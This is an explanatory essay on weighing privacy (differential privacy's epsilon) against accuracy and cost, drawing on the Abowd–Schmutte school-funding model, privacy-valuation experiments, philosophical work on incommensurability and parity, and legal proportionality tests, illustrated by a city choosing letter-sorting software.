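1. **Noise.** Each district's count receives random noise with an average squared error of 2/ε². With L districts, the total is 2L/ε². A child belongs to only one district, so ε for the whole country is the same as for a single district.
2. **The gain from a higher ε.** One more unit of ε lowers that total by 4L/ε³. The gain is large when ε is small and shrinks quickly as ε grows.
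3. **The value of the gain.** An error of one child moves an amount equal to that state's spending per pupil. The model measures the harm by squaring each district's funding error, so a squared error of one child counts as C², the average squared spending per pupil.
4. **The harm from a higher ε.** Each of N children loses k dollars for every unit of ε, so one more unit costs N · k.

A number η (eta) sets how much privacy counts relative to misallocation. The best ε is where the weighted harm equals the gain:

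4L/ε³ = η · N · k / C².

There are about 13,000 districts and 46 million school-age children, and C² is about 20 million. Abowd and Schmutte set k to $1,400, based on a Department of Justice estimate of the average loss among identity theft victims who lost money. With η = 1, the right-hand side is 46,000,000 × 1,400 / 20,000,000 = 3,220. The left-hand side is 52,000/ε³, so ε³ is about 16 and ε is 2.52.

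The table shows how the balance changes. Both rows give the effect of one more unit of ε, in billions:

| ε | 1 | 2 | 2.52 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misallocation avoided (squared dollars) | 1,040 | 130 | 65 | 39 | 16 |
| Harm to privacy (dollars) | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

At an ε of 2.52, the root-mean-square funding error (the square root of the average squared error) is $2,509 per district, or about 70 cents per pupil. This is equivalent to miscounting by a little over half a child.

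The weights need not be equal. Misallocation affects the whole population, and Abowd and Schmutte suggest that η could be the number of children divided by the number of other people, which they put at about 0.15. They also work out what happens if an agency simply sets ε at 0.1, since privacy advocates usually recommend values well below 1.

| Choice | ε | Typical error per district | Error per pupil |
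|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 |
| η = 0.15 | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 |
| ε fixed in advance | 0.1 | about $63,000 | about $18 |

By their estimate, $18 would pay for seven days of school lunches for one pupil. But even the smallest error, $2,509, affects small districts more. The noise is the same size in every district, so the error is about 70 cents per pupil in an average district of about 3,500 pupils and $50 per pupil in a district of 50.

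Abowd and Schmutte offer this as an illustration, not a description of the Census Bureau's practice. It is more useful than ε alone because an official can see that lowering ε from 2.52 to 0.1 multiplies the typical error by 25, and can ask whether the extra protection is worth that much school money.

### How far the answer moves

The paper does not test how much its answer depends on the inputs. The figures in the next table are new calculations with the same formula or a variant of it, all at η = 1:

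| Change | Best ε | Typical error per district |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | $2,500 |
| Harm of $140 instead of $1,400 | 5.4 | $1,200 |
| Harm of $14,000 | 1.2 | $5,400 |
| Money counted in thousands of dollars | 0.25 | $25,000 |
| Money counted in cents | 11.7 | $540 |
| Harm grows with exp(ε) − 1 instead of ε | 1.5 | $4,200 |
| Each misallocated dollar counts as one dollar | 0.03 | $210,000 |

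The first two changes are reassuring because ε is cubed in the formula, so a tenfold error in the estimated harm changes ε by a factor of only 2.15. A rough estimate of the harm would be enough if nothing else were uncertain.

Counting in thousands of dollars instead of dollars divides ε by ten, although the choice of unit should not matter. The total adds harm to privacy, in dollars, to misallocation, in squared dollars, so changing the unit affects them differently, as it did with the Dutch pollution figures. In thousands of dollars, k falls from 1,400 to 1.4, but C² falls from 20 million to 20. The right-hand side becomes a thousand times larger, and ε falls from 2.5 to 0.25.

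The formula is not wrong, since setting η to 0.001 would bring the answer back to 2.52. But setting η = 1 makes one dollar of harm to privacy count the same as one squared dollar of misallocation, so an error of $2,509 in one district counts as much as $6.3 million of harm to children's privacy. Few officials who chose "equal weights" would intend this.

If each misallocated dollar counts as one dollar instead, the best ε falls to 0.03. The case for such strong privacy depends on setting k to $1,400, which is the loss of someone who has already become a victim of identity theft. In Abowd and Schmutte's derivation, the harm to a person is (exp(ε) − 1) times the loss that the person would expect without being in the data, or roughly ε times that loss for small ε. So k should be an expected loss, like the base cost E. Using $1,400 for every child assumes that all 46 million would suffer identity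 theft anyway. If 1 in 100 would, k should be $14, and the original formula gives an ε of 11.7. With exp(ε) − 1 in place of ε, it gives 3.6.

Identity theft is also an odd proxy for the harm that a count of poor children could cause. A child might suffer more if classmates learned about the family's income, and no government department publishes an estimate of that harm.

The formula also uses only the average harm. Suppose 1 child in 100 would lose $100,000, perhaps because a violent parent could trace the family, and the other 99 would lose about $400 each. The average is still $1,400, so the formula gives the same answer. Summing over all children treats the large loss as if they all shared it, although the children at risk would bear it alone.

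### What people pay and what they accept

Economists can observe what people give up for privacy instead of guessing at losses. The standard measures are willingness to pay, the most someone would pay to get something, and willingness to accept, the least they would take to give it up. The two should be nearly equal for small sums.

In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered 349 female shoppers near Pittsburgh a gift card for filling in a short survey. One card held $10 and was anonymous. The other held $12, but the researchers could link its purchases to the shopper's name. Some women received one card and could swap it for the other, while the rest chose between the two.

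| Situation | Share ending up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous card and could swap | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Held the $12 card and could swap | 9.7% |

All four groups faced the same two cards, so a woman who knew what her privacy was worth should have chosen the same card in any group. Yet about half of those who started with the anonymous card refused an extra $2 to give it up, while fewer than one in ten of those who started with the other card gave up $2 to become anonymous. The order in which the cards were described had a weaker effect, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a check where the anonymous card was also worth more, 95.7% took it, so the women seem to have understood the offer.

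To quantify the gap, Acquisti and colleagues assume that each woman valued anonymity at either nothing or exactly $2. The average value is then $1.04 among those who started with the anonymous card and $0.19 among those who started with the other, a ratio of 5.47. The usual ratio for ordinary private goods is 2.92. The experiment could show only whether a woman's price was above or below $2, so the 5.47 depends on the assumption, though the difference between 52.1% and 9.7% does not.

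The gap between what people would pay to protect their data and what they would accept to give it up grows with larger sums. In a survey of 2,416 Americans (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019, *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*), the median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 a month to allow access to it. People asked for more when the researchers mentioned health data than when they mentioned demographic data. No money was at stake, so the $80 may partly be a way of refusing. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor whom Acquisti and colleagues quote, suggests that sellers name high prices to signal that their dignity is not for sale.

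A review of this research, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), reports the same pattern for advertising based on people's browsing. Most people in one group would not pay a dollar to avoid it, and most in another would not accept a dollar to allow it. Anyone who quotes only one of these results can conclude that people do not care about privacy or that they care a great deal, depending on which one they choose.

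Although some earlier experiments found people reluctant to pay for privacy, participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) paid more than the expected loss for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. The study suggests this may be partly because the label removed the risk completely and the consequences of a leak were easy to calculate. The city's ε only lowers a risk, by an amount that most residents could not work out, so they might pay much less for it than for a guarantee.

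People's willingness to share their data also depends on who wants it and whether they offer money. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) asked users of X about giving their data to university researchers. Offers of money, from a single research team or through a marketplace, raised willingness by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with asking for a donation. A higher suggested marketplace price did not raise it further. Willingness was 5 to 6 points lower when the buyer was a private company, and a privacy-protection feature made no difference. If people respond to being paid but not to how much, their answers are little help in estimating what a unit of privacy is worth.

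Before running any survey, a public body that wants to use such prices has to decide which one applies, which is a legal and moral question. If letter-writers are entitled to keep their letters private, the right price is what they would accept to give that up, and if the city is entitled to use the letters, it is what they would pay to stop it. In the school-funding formula, a 16-fold gap like the one between $5 and $80 would change ε by a factor of about 2.5.

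The choice of ε can also change the data. If a stronger privacy guarantee persuades more people to answer a survey, or to answer it truthfully, the better data makes up for some of the accuracy lost to noise. *Privacy Elasticity* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against Abowd and Schmutte, whose Pareto front stays the same whatever ε the agency picks. The paper measures how much people's behaviour changes when exp(ε) changes by 1%.

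Their laboratory experiment put 328 people into groups of eight. Each person divided $10 between a private account and a group account that benefited everyone. An experimenter then read out each person's contribution, with noise added, while that person stood facing the group. People gave slightly more when privacy was weaker. A 1% rise in exp(ε) increased contributions by about 0.07%, while a 1% rise in the cost of giving reduced them by 0.23%. If the privacy effect held at that rate over a wide range, raising ε from 1 to 4 would increase contributions by about 23%.

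This measures how people behave when others watch them give, so it does not predict how many would answer a census, where weaker privacy would more likely discourage people from taking part. Dekel and colleagues also analyse a firm that needs its customers' consent to collect data and cares only about accuracy. The firm would offer privacy only if participation responded very strongly to it. Dekel and colleagues think this response is currently weak in many real settings, partly because few people know how well their data are protected.

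### Break-even analysis

When people can't agree on the price of something, an analyst can ask what price would justify a decision. Regulators use this method, called break-even analysis, for rules whose costs are known but whose benefits are hard to value. Judging whether a benefit exceeds some amount is often easier than estimating its size.

For school funding, suppose an agency wants an ε of 0.1. In Abowd and Schmutte's formula with η = 1, that is the best choice only if each unit of ε costs each child

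4L · C² / (N · ε³) = 52,000 × 20,000,000 / (46,000,000 × 0.001),

or about $22.6 million. No one believes that a count of poor children does that much harm, so an ε of 0.1 seems indefensible. But the result inherits the squared dollars. If each misallocated dollar counts as one dollar, the break-even harm is about $126 per child, which is not obviously too high. Before trusting a break-even figure, an official should therefore check how the analysis values the side that it does price.

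The city gains $14,900 a year for each unit of ε it adds by moving from A to C, and $3,000 for each unit it adds by moving from C to D. If the archive holds letters from 10,000 people, C is the best choice when a unit of ε does each of them between 30 cents and $1.49 of harm a year. If the harm is lower, the city should install D, and if it is higher, A.

A councillor may still find it hard to imagine 30 cents' worth of ε, but the compensation formula restates the question in terms of risk. C could add as much as 53.6 times each person's base cost, against 0.65 times for A, a difference of about 53 times the base cost. The $52,000 gain comes to $5.20 a person, which covers the extra risk only if the base cost is below 10 cents a year. For the man who would lose $5,000 if his employer heard about his debts, the base cost is that low only if the chance of the employer finding out some other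 way is less than 1 in 50,000 a year.

With the 1 in 1,000 chance from earlier, C fails this test by a wide margin and the city should install A. But the formula assumes that the software leaks as much as ε permits, and real attackers usually learn much less. If C multiplied the man's risk by 1.5 instead of 55, its extra harm would be at most $2.50 a year, and C would pass. The city's decision then depends on how much it trusts its tests of what attackers can do.

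## Whether privacy and accuracy can be compared at all

Weights, surveys and prices all assume that option A is better than option C, worse than C or exactly as good, and that the city only has to find out which. Some philosophers and judges doubt this. Their doubts often mix up three claims:

- **No common unit.** Nothing measures privacy and accuracy on one scale, the way dollars measure both rent and wages.
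- **Hard to know.** One option may be better, but nobody can tell which.
- **No fact.** Neither option is better, and they are not equally good either.

Incommensurable items literally "lack a common measure", but Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that philosophers have used the word for many loosely related ideas. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, for example, it covers any two options where neither is better and the two are not equally good. "Incomparable" is a clearer word for the claim that there is no fact about how two options compare.

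One option can be better than another even when no common unit measures both. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the problem to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no two whole numbers give the ratio between a square's side and its diagonal, though the diagonal is plainly longer. The city can also rank some options without a common unit. A version of A that cut ε from 0.5 to 0.49 but sorted only 20% of letters correctly would be worse than A, even though neither dominates the other. There can also be a fact about which option is better when that fact is hard to know, just as there is a correct count of the letters in the archive that mention a dog, although nobody has counted them.

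A claim that one option is "better" must also specify in what respect. A protects letter-writers better than C does, and C is better at getting letters to the right office. The dispute is about which is the better way for the city to handle its post, all things considered.

### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that there is sometimes no fact about which option is better uses a small change to one option. Suppose an official is comparing options A and C. A has an ε of 0.5, is 70% accurate and costs $80,000, while C has an ε of 4, is 86% accurate and costs $60,000.

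1. After careful thought, she judges that neither A nor C is better than the other.
2. A's supplier offers a $1,000 discount. A at $79,000 is better than A at $80,000, because it dominates it.
3. She does not judge the cheaper A to be better than C. A $1,000 discount seems too small to settle the matter.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C, including the cheaper A.
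5. So A and C are not equally good. Since neither is better, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar argument about choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. No single weighted sum can reproduce the official's judgements, because if it makes A and C tie, a one-dollar discount on A would break the tie.

The argument depends on steps 1 and 3 being true, but the official knows only that neither option seems better to her. There are four main explanations for why neither seems better.

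### Four explanations

Raz's explanation is that A and C are incomparable. The reasons for each option are real, but they don't combine into an overall ranking. If he is right, no further research will settle the choice, and either option is reasonable.

Ruth Chang's "chaining argument" is a strong objection to this view. Suppose C's accuracy falls by a tenth of a point at a time. After 660 steps it is 20%, and A is clearly better, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that such a small change on a single objective cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If she is right, A is comparable with every version of C in the series, including the original.

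Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides the usual three. Two options are "on a par" when they differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of overall value, as Mozart and Michelangelo may be in creativity. Chang holds that A and C are on a par, and reserves the word "incomparable" for options with no positive relation between them. On this view, the official can say something about how A and C compare, and she can settle the choice by committing herself to one of them, for example by making confidentiality a principle of the office.

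Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", just as the puzzle of the heap relies on the vagueness of "heap". Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Likewise, a change of a tenth of a point may never seem to make A and C incomparable, although several hundred such changes could.

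John Broome thinks vagueness explains the whole problem. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, he compares "better" with "redder". Some purples are neither clearly redder than a certain orange nor clearly less red, because "redder" has no exact meaning. It can be made exact in several acceptable ways, which philosophers call sharpenings, and so can "better". A is better than C on some sharpenings and worse on others, so "A is better than C" is neither true nor false.

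On this view, if C's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the claim that C is better should become steadily stronger, even while it remains unsettled. It is not obvious how Raz's view could account for this, since it treats two options as either incomparable or not.

Broome's original argument for vagueness used a principle that Luke Elson has since refuted. The principle was that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. In Elson's counterexample, he prefers large countries for holidays and doesn't care about size otherwise. China is large, Ireland is not and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely large when it is compared with Ireland, but definitely not large when it is compared with China. Broome accepts the counterexample but still thinks that vagueness explains hard choices best.

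Chang's main objection is that vague questions can be settled by decree. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, people can agree to call him bald, and there is nothing left to ask. But if the city decrees that "better" will be used in a way that puts A ahead of C, residents can still ask whether it chose the right software. Defenders of the vagueness view reply that the question only feels open because the stakes are high or because others might have decreed otherwise. Chang answers that it stays open even when little depends on it, as when a teacher judges which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful.

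The last explanation is that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, but the official doesn't know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists a linguistic argument for this view, made by Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl among others. They argue that one of any two things must be at least as good as the other, and that the same holds for every comparative, including "taller" and "redder". If this view is right, a single dollar could change which option is better. Chang finds it hard to believe that such precise facts always exist and that people are too stupid to discover them.

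The city can partly test whether the official is unable to choose because she lacks facts. Suppose she learned that C would expose exactly three letter-writers over ten years and A none, and that C would send 8,000 more letters a year to the right office. If she could then choose, she had been missing facts, and the city should spend more on testing what attackers can do. If she still could not, the remaining problem would be about values, which testing the software would not solve.

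### Sets of admissible weights

The official can allow every set of weights she considers reasonable, rather than picking one, and rank one option above another only if its weighted sum is higher under all of them.

Suppose she gives cost a weight of 0.2 and allows any privacy weight from 0.5 to 0.7, with accuracy getting the rest. With privacy scored on ε, the options score as follows at the two ends of the range:

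| Option | Privacy weight 0.5 | Privacy weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.550 | 0.750 |
| A with a $1,000 discount | 0.555 | 0.755 |
| B | 0.534 | 0.683 |
| C | 0.706 | 0.672 |
| D | 0.500 | 0.300 |

Checking the two ends of the range of admissible weights is enough, because each score changes in a straight line between them. C beats A at one end and A beats C at the other, so neither ranks higher. The discounted A beats the original at both ends but still beats C at only one, so the model reproduces the official's judgements. A would have to become about $31,000 a year cheaper to beat C under every admissible weight.

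A scores better than B and D at both ends of the range of weights, so this method excludes them, which the Pareto test could not do. If every set of positive weights were admissible, the method would give the same result as the Pareto test, and if only one set were admissible, it would be an ordinary weighted sum. The official can start with a wide range and narrow it as far as she can justify.

Giving each option a range of scores would work less well than using a set of weights. A's scores run from 0.550 to 0.750 and the discounted A's from 0.555 to 0.755, so the ranges overlap almost completely and don't show that the discounted A is plainly better. A set of weights avoids this problem because it compares the two options under the same weights each time. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues more generally that no representation of values as intervals is compatible with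 parity.

The explanations differ on what makes a weight admissible. For Broome, each admissible weight could represent a sharpening of "better". Wlodek Rabinowicz defines value by the preferences that are reasonable to have. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one, so an admissible weight is one that a reasonable person could hold. He models this idea formally in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, and the model also allows for vagueness. His account suits a public body because the residents it serves may reasonably disagree.

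But the limits of the range are as hard to justify as a single weight. If the lower limit were 0.64 instead of 0.5, A would win outright. An official who cannot defend a privacy weight of 0.6 may also be unable to explain why 0.5 is reasonable and 0.49 is not.

If privacy weights from 0.3 to 0.8 are admissible, no single option beats B at every weight, because A beats it only at the high end and C only at the low end. Yet B is not the best option at any weight in the range. Andersson and Herlitz describe two rules that treat this case differently. Amartya Sen's rule permits an option if no alternative is better, so it permits B. A rule proposed by Broome requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative on at least one sharpening (here, one weight in the range), so it rules B out.

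Incomparability can also occur within a single objective, and then the wording of the Pareto test matters. Some writers say "not worse" in place of "at least as good", which makes no difference for plain numbers such as ε. Suppose, however, that the city judges privacy by both ε and the years it stores each letter:

| Option | ε | Years of storage | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | $80,002 |
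| Y | 4 | 1 | $80,001 |
| Z | 1 | 10 | $80,000 |

If the privacy of Y is incomparable with that of both X and Z, requiring only "not worse" leads to a circular ranking. Y beats X because it is a dollar cheaper, and Z beats Y for the same reason, but X is better than Z because a year less of storage is surely worth $2. Hedden makes the same objection to the version of the principle about people's welfare, and argues that several well-known arguments in ethics and decision theory fail because they rely on "not worse".

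### Being led step by step to a worse outcome

Critics argue that incomplete rankings can cost people money. Suppose the city uses A at the discounted price of $79,000. A salesman offers to replace it with C. Neither is better, so the city may accept. A year later, another salesman offers to replace C with A at the full price of $80,000. Again neither is better, so the city may accept. It now pays $1,000 a year more for the software it started with. The city could then reasonably pay a $500 fee to get the discount back, and the salesmen could start again. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

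One reply is that the city should make a plan and stick to it, so if it has chosen C over A, it should refuse to go back to A. Another is that it should look ahead and turn down the first offer if it can see where the series leads. Andersson and Herlitz object that it is unclear why changing a plan should be irrational when the options themselves are no worse than before, and that looking ahead can rule out options that no other option beats.

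Broome thinks vagueness explains what went wrong. On every sharpening, at least one of the two swaps was a mistake. Replacing the discounted A with C is an improvement only if the privacy weight is below about 0.629, and replacing C with the full-price A is an improvement only if it is above about 0.633. Each swap is therefore an improvement on some admissible weight, but no weight makes both improvements. Broome adds that the first swap does not oblige the city to refuse the second, because an official who has come to regret the first may reasonably reverse it at some cost.

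Chang sees nothing irrational in the series. Someone might give up a banking career for interior design and later return to a banking job without the bonus. Reasonable people change direction, and they can do so when they face a hard choice, even if they lose something by it. The loss is limited, because the new option must still be on a par with the one they give up.

A public body spends other people's money, so it has less freedom than Chang's banker. A newly elected council could defend paying $1,000 more to return to stronger privacy, but a purchasing office with the same staff and no new reasons could not defend switching back and forth every year. To guard against such switching, the city can record the range of weights that each decision assumed and ask for an explanation when the ranges for two decisions do not overlap.

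### Privacy as a right that limits the options

The discussion so far assumes that the city may give up some privacy for a large enough gain elsewhere. On another view, privacy is a right that rules out some options before any weighing begins. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints". If residents have a right to an ε of at most 1, the city may choose only A or B, and no gain in accuracy can justify C.

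The calculation is the same as in the threshold method, but the reason for the limit is different. An official using the threshold method may loosen a limit after seeing how much it reduces accuracy, whereas a right is not supposed to be set aside just because violating it would be beneficial.

Setting a limit is also different from giving privacy priority over everything else. The philosopher James Griffin says that one value "trumps" another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. If privacy trumped accuracy, the city could not use the archive, because software that ignored the letters would have an ε of 0. A limit of ε = 1 lets the city use the archive and consider accuracy and cost when choosing between A and B.

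The view works best for limits on kinds of use, such as a ban on searching the letters for residents with a mental illness. It is harder to apply to a risk that varies by degree. If an attacker starts from even odds, raising ε from 1 to 1.01 raises the highest confidence they can reach from 73.1% to 73.3%. It seems arbitrary that the first value of ε should respect a right and the second violate it. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, though, and few people think that drivers should therefore decide for each journey how fast to go.

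Conflicts between rights are more serious. A family may lose its home if the software misfiles a letter about an eviction, so suppose residents also have a right to a service that is at least 80% accurate. None of the four options has both an ε of at most 1 and an accuracy of at least 80%. The city must then give up the software or relax one of the limits, and deciding which limit to relax means weighing the two rights after all.

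### How courts weigh rights

Many constitutional courts weigh rights with a proportionality test. As Petersen (2013) describes it in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, a court asks whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether any equally effective measure would restrict the right less, and finally whether the gain justifies the restriction.

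Petersen compares the search for a less restrictive measure to the Pareto principle, because the search holds the benefit constant and avoids comparing unlike values. The German scholar Bernhard Schlink would end the test there and leave the weighing to elected politicians. But this test, like the Pareto test, would rule out very little. The city could defend option D, with its ε of 10, because every more private option is less accurate. Jochen von Bernstorff would therefore add fixed limits that no measure may cross.

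The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy defends the final weighing with a formula:

W(i, j) = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ).

Here i is the right that the measure restricts and j is the competing aim. I is the intensity of the restriction on each side, W is the general weight of each principle, and R is the reliability of the factual assumptions. The right takes priority if the result is above 1, the competing aim takes priority if it is below 1, and a result of exactly 1 is a stalemate.

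Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, grades interference with a right as light, moderate or serious, and illustrates the grades with a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, used a slur about his disability. A lower court ordered it to pay 12,000 Deutschmarks in damages, which the Federal Constitutional Court considered a serious restriction of free expression. The Constitutional Court found that the first phrase did the officer moderate harm at most, because it belonged to a series of jokes about well-known people's birth names, and so did not justify damages. It found that the slur seriously violated his personality rights, and let the damages for it stand. Alexy argues that the weighing was not arbitrary, because the judges gave reasons for each grade.

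Multiplying and dividing the grades requires more than reasons, however. Suppose a court reviews the city's plan to replace A with C. It considers the loss of privacy serious, but the evidence for it only half as reliable as it could be, because most attacks fail. It considers the improvement in handling letters moderately important and the evidence for it solid. The two principles have equal weight in general. The outcome then depends on which numbers stand for the three grades:

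| Light, moderate, serious | Privacy | Handling of letters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.75, so the city may use C |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1, a stalemate |
| 1, 3, 9 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1.5, so the city may not use C |

The court's judgements in words are the same in every row. The formula needs a ratio scale, on which "serious" is a definite multiple of "moderate". According to Petersen, even Alexy concedes that constitutional values have no such scale.

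Some scholars try to avoid the problem by comparing percentages. A measure passes if, for example, it achieves 20% of the greatest possible public benefit and takes away 10% of a right. Petersen objects that this gives the right and the benefit equal weight in general, which is the same difficulty that arises when normalised scores are weighted equally. The method also requires numbers that judges cannot provide, such as whether a mocking film restricts religious freedom by 30%, 40% or 50%.

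In *Bendix Autolite Corp. v. Midwesco Enterprises* (1988), a case about how far a US state may burden interstate trade, Justice Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". A reply to Petersen, *On Apples and Oranges*, argues that the image is misleading because length and weight have no common ranking, while competing rights are more like apples and oranges, which people often rank. Scalia's comparison also doesn't specify in what respect to compare the line and the rock. If the question were which could hold a door open, the answer would be the rock. For the city, the question is which software serves residents better, and privacy and accuracy are both relevant to that.

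Scalia's complaint is stronger as an argument about who should decide. Critics of balancing say that judges have only their own preferences to weigh values by, and that this task belongs to elected politicians, whom voters can remove. Petersen accepts part of this but notes that legislatures may neglect minorities and favour well-organised lobbies, so courts need some way to check them. The people in the city's archive are a minority that politicians might neglect in this way, and some of them no longer live in the city or vote.

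The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also objects that if a court may weigh a right against any public benefit, the right loses its special force and becomes one interest among others. Alexy tries to answer this objection in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*. The *Titanic* case gives Alexy a partial reply, since the court treated the slur as a violation so serious that even a serious restriction of free expression was acceptable. On this account, weighing can itself produce firm limits, because very serious violations are almost never justified. How firm these limits are still depends on how judges grade each violation.

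### Putting a price on protected values

People may also object to the act of weighing privacy against money, whatever the result. Raz gives the example of someone offered money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks this is because part of being a companion is refusing to treat companionship as exchangeable for money, not because companionship is worth more than the sum offered. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on social conventions.

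The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested such reactions in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Participants judged a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for deliberating longer.

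Hospitals with limited budgets weigh lives against money every day, so these reactions don't show that the two are incomparable. They suggest that a council could lose residents' trust by openly debating what the letter-writers' privacy is worth in dollars, even if it then chose the most private option. Residents might accept the debate more readily if it compared the harm to a tenant whose debts could become known with the harm to a tenant whose eviction letter could go astray. That would be a fair description of the choice between privacy and accuracy, as long as the council also told residents that C is $20,000 a year cheaper than A.

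## Choosing when no weights are agreed

The letter-sorting city has to install something even if its councillors never agree on weights, or if some of them think that weighing privacy against accuracy makes no sense. They can use several procedures that don't need weights. Each needs some other input, such as a limit or a starting point, and that input can determine the outcome as much as a weight would.

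### Setting a limit

With the threshold method, the council only has to agree on the highest ε it will accept, and the city then takes the most accurate option within that limit. With a limit of 5, that is C. *Accuracy First* (2017) instead starts from a required accuracy and looks for the strongest privacy that achieves it. If the city needs at least 85% accuracy, it again chooses C. The search uses the confidential data itself, and the extra privacy loss from searching grows only with the logarithm of the number of privacy levels searched. But the resulting ε depends on the data, so the city could not promise letter-writers a figure in advance.

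A limit implies a trade-off rate, even if nobody states one. If cost is ignored, a city with a limit of 5 accepts the step from B to C, which gains 4 points of accuracy per unit of ε, but refuses the step from C to D, which gains 0.7 points per unit. The limit is therefore consistent with any rate between 0.7 and 4.

On a smooth front, the limit corresponds to a single rate, which economists call its shadow price. This is how fast the best achievable accuracy rises as the limit loosens. In Yang and colleagues' small model, where accuracy is 1 − ½ · exp(−ε), the rate is ½ · exp(−ε):

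| Limit on ε | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 81.6 | 93.2 | 99.7 |
| Implied rate (points per unit of ε) | 18.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |

Officials could defend any of these limits as reasonable, yet the first implies a value for privacy over 50 times as high as the last does. An official who picks a limit of 1 should ask whether she would really turn down extra accuracy at a rate of 18 points per unit.

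A front has no single rate at a corner. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows this for limits in general. A limit that does not restrict the choice has a shadow price of zero. The city's short list is an extreme case. Loosening the limit from 5 to 9 changes nothing, while tightening it from 4 to 3.9 replaces C with B and loses 12 points. Setting the limit without seeing the table is therefore risky. But an official who has seen the table can get any option, because limits of 0.5, 1, 4 and 10 lead to A, B, C and D.

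The method also ignores improvements beyond the limit, as *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) points out. With an ε limit of 5, an option with an ε of 4 and 86% accuracy would rank above one with an ε of 1 and 85.9%, though few people who care about privacy would make that choice.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic optimisation, the city picks the option that does best on its most important objective and uses the next objective only to break ties. The council has to agree on the order of the objectives but not on their weights.

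If privacy comes first, A wins whatever the order of accuracy and cost, because no other option ties with it on ε. If accuracy or cost comes first, D wins, so no order selects B or C. The judgement in this method is extreme, because no gain on a lower-ranked objective can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher-ranked one. On this table, the method has the same effect as putting a very large weight on the first objective. For example, with privacy scored on ε and cost left out, any privacy weight above 0.79 also selects A.

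Ignoring small differences in ε is one possible repair, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose the city treats two ε values as equal if they are at most 3 apart, and then compares accuracy. B beats A because their ε values count as equal and B is more accurate, and C beats B for the same reason. But A and C are 3.5 apart, so A beats C on privacy. The city can avoid the circle by measuring every option from the best available ε, so that every option with an ε of up to 3.5 counts as equally private. B then wins, but this is the same as the threshold method with a limit of 3.5.

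Strict priority makes more sense when the first objective is a yes-or-no requirement, such as legality. Many options can then meet it, and the later objectives are used to choose between them.

### Knee points

A knee point is a place on the front where a small gain on one objective starts to require a large loss on another. Knee points are attractive because finding them requires only the front itself. But Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025) note in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* that no numerical definition of a knee is widely accepted.

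One common definition applies to two objectives. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025), a paper on predicting when structures fail, uses it as follows. Normalise both objectives to the range 0 to 1, draw a straight line between the two ends of the front, and choose the point farthest from the line. For the city's privacy and accuracy scores, s₁ and s₂, an option's distance on the better side of the line is

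(s₁ + s₂ − 1)/√2.

With privacy scored on ε, the formula gives 0.31 for C and 0.10 for B, so C is the knee. But the formula is largest where s₁ + s₂ is largest, so the knee is the winner under equal weights and has the same problems with scales. If the supplier adds the decoy option F from the equal-weights example, the knee moves to D. If the city scores privacy by the highest belief that an attacker starting from even odds could reach, B and C both lie on the wrong side of the line, and there is no knee.

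Giovannelli and colleagues propose a definition that stays closer to the verbal one. For each option, look at every possible move to another option and divide the gain on one objective by the loss on the other. The largest of these ratios shows how tempting it is to leave, and the knee is the option with the smallest. These are the results for the city:

| Option | Largest ratio, accuracy in percentage points | Largest ratio, accuracy as a fraction |
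|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | **0.08** |
| B | 4 | 12.5 |
| C | **0.67** | 25 |
| D | 1.5 | 150 |

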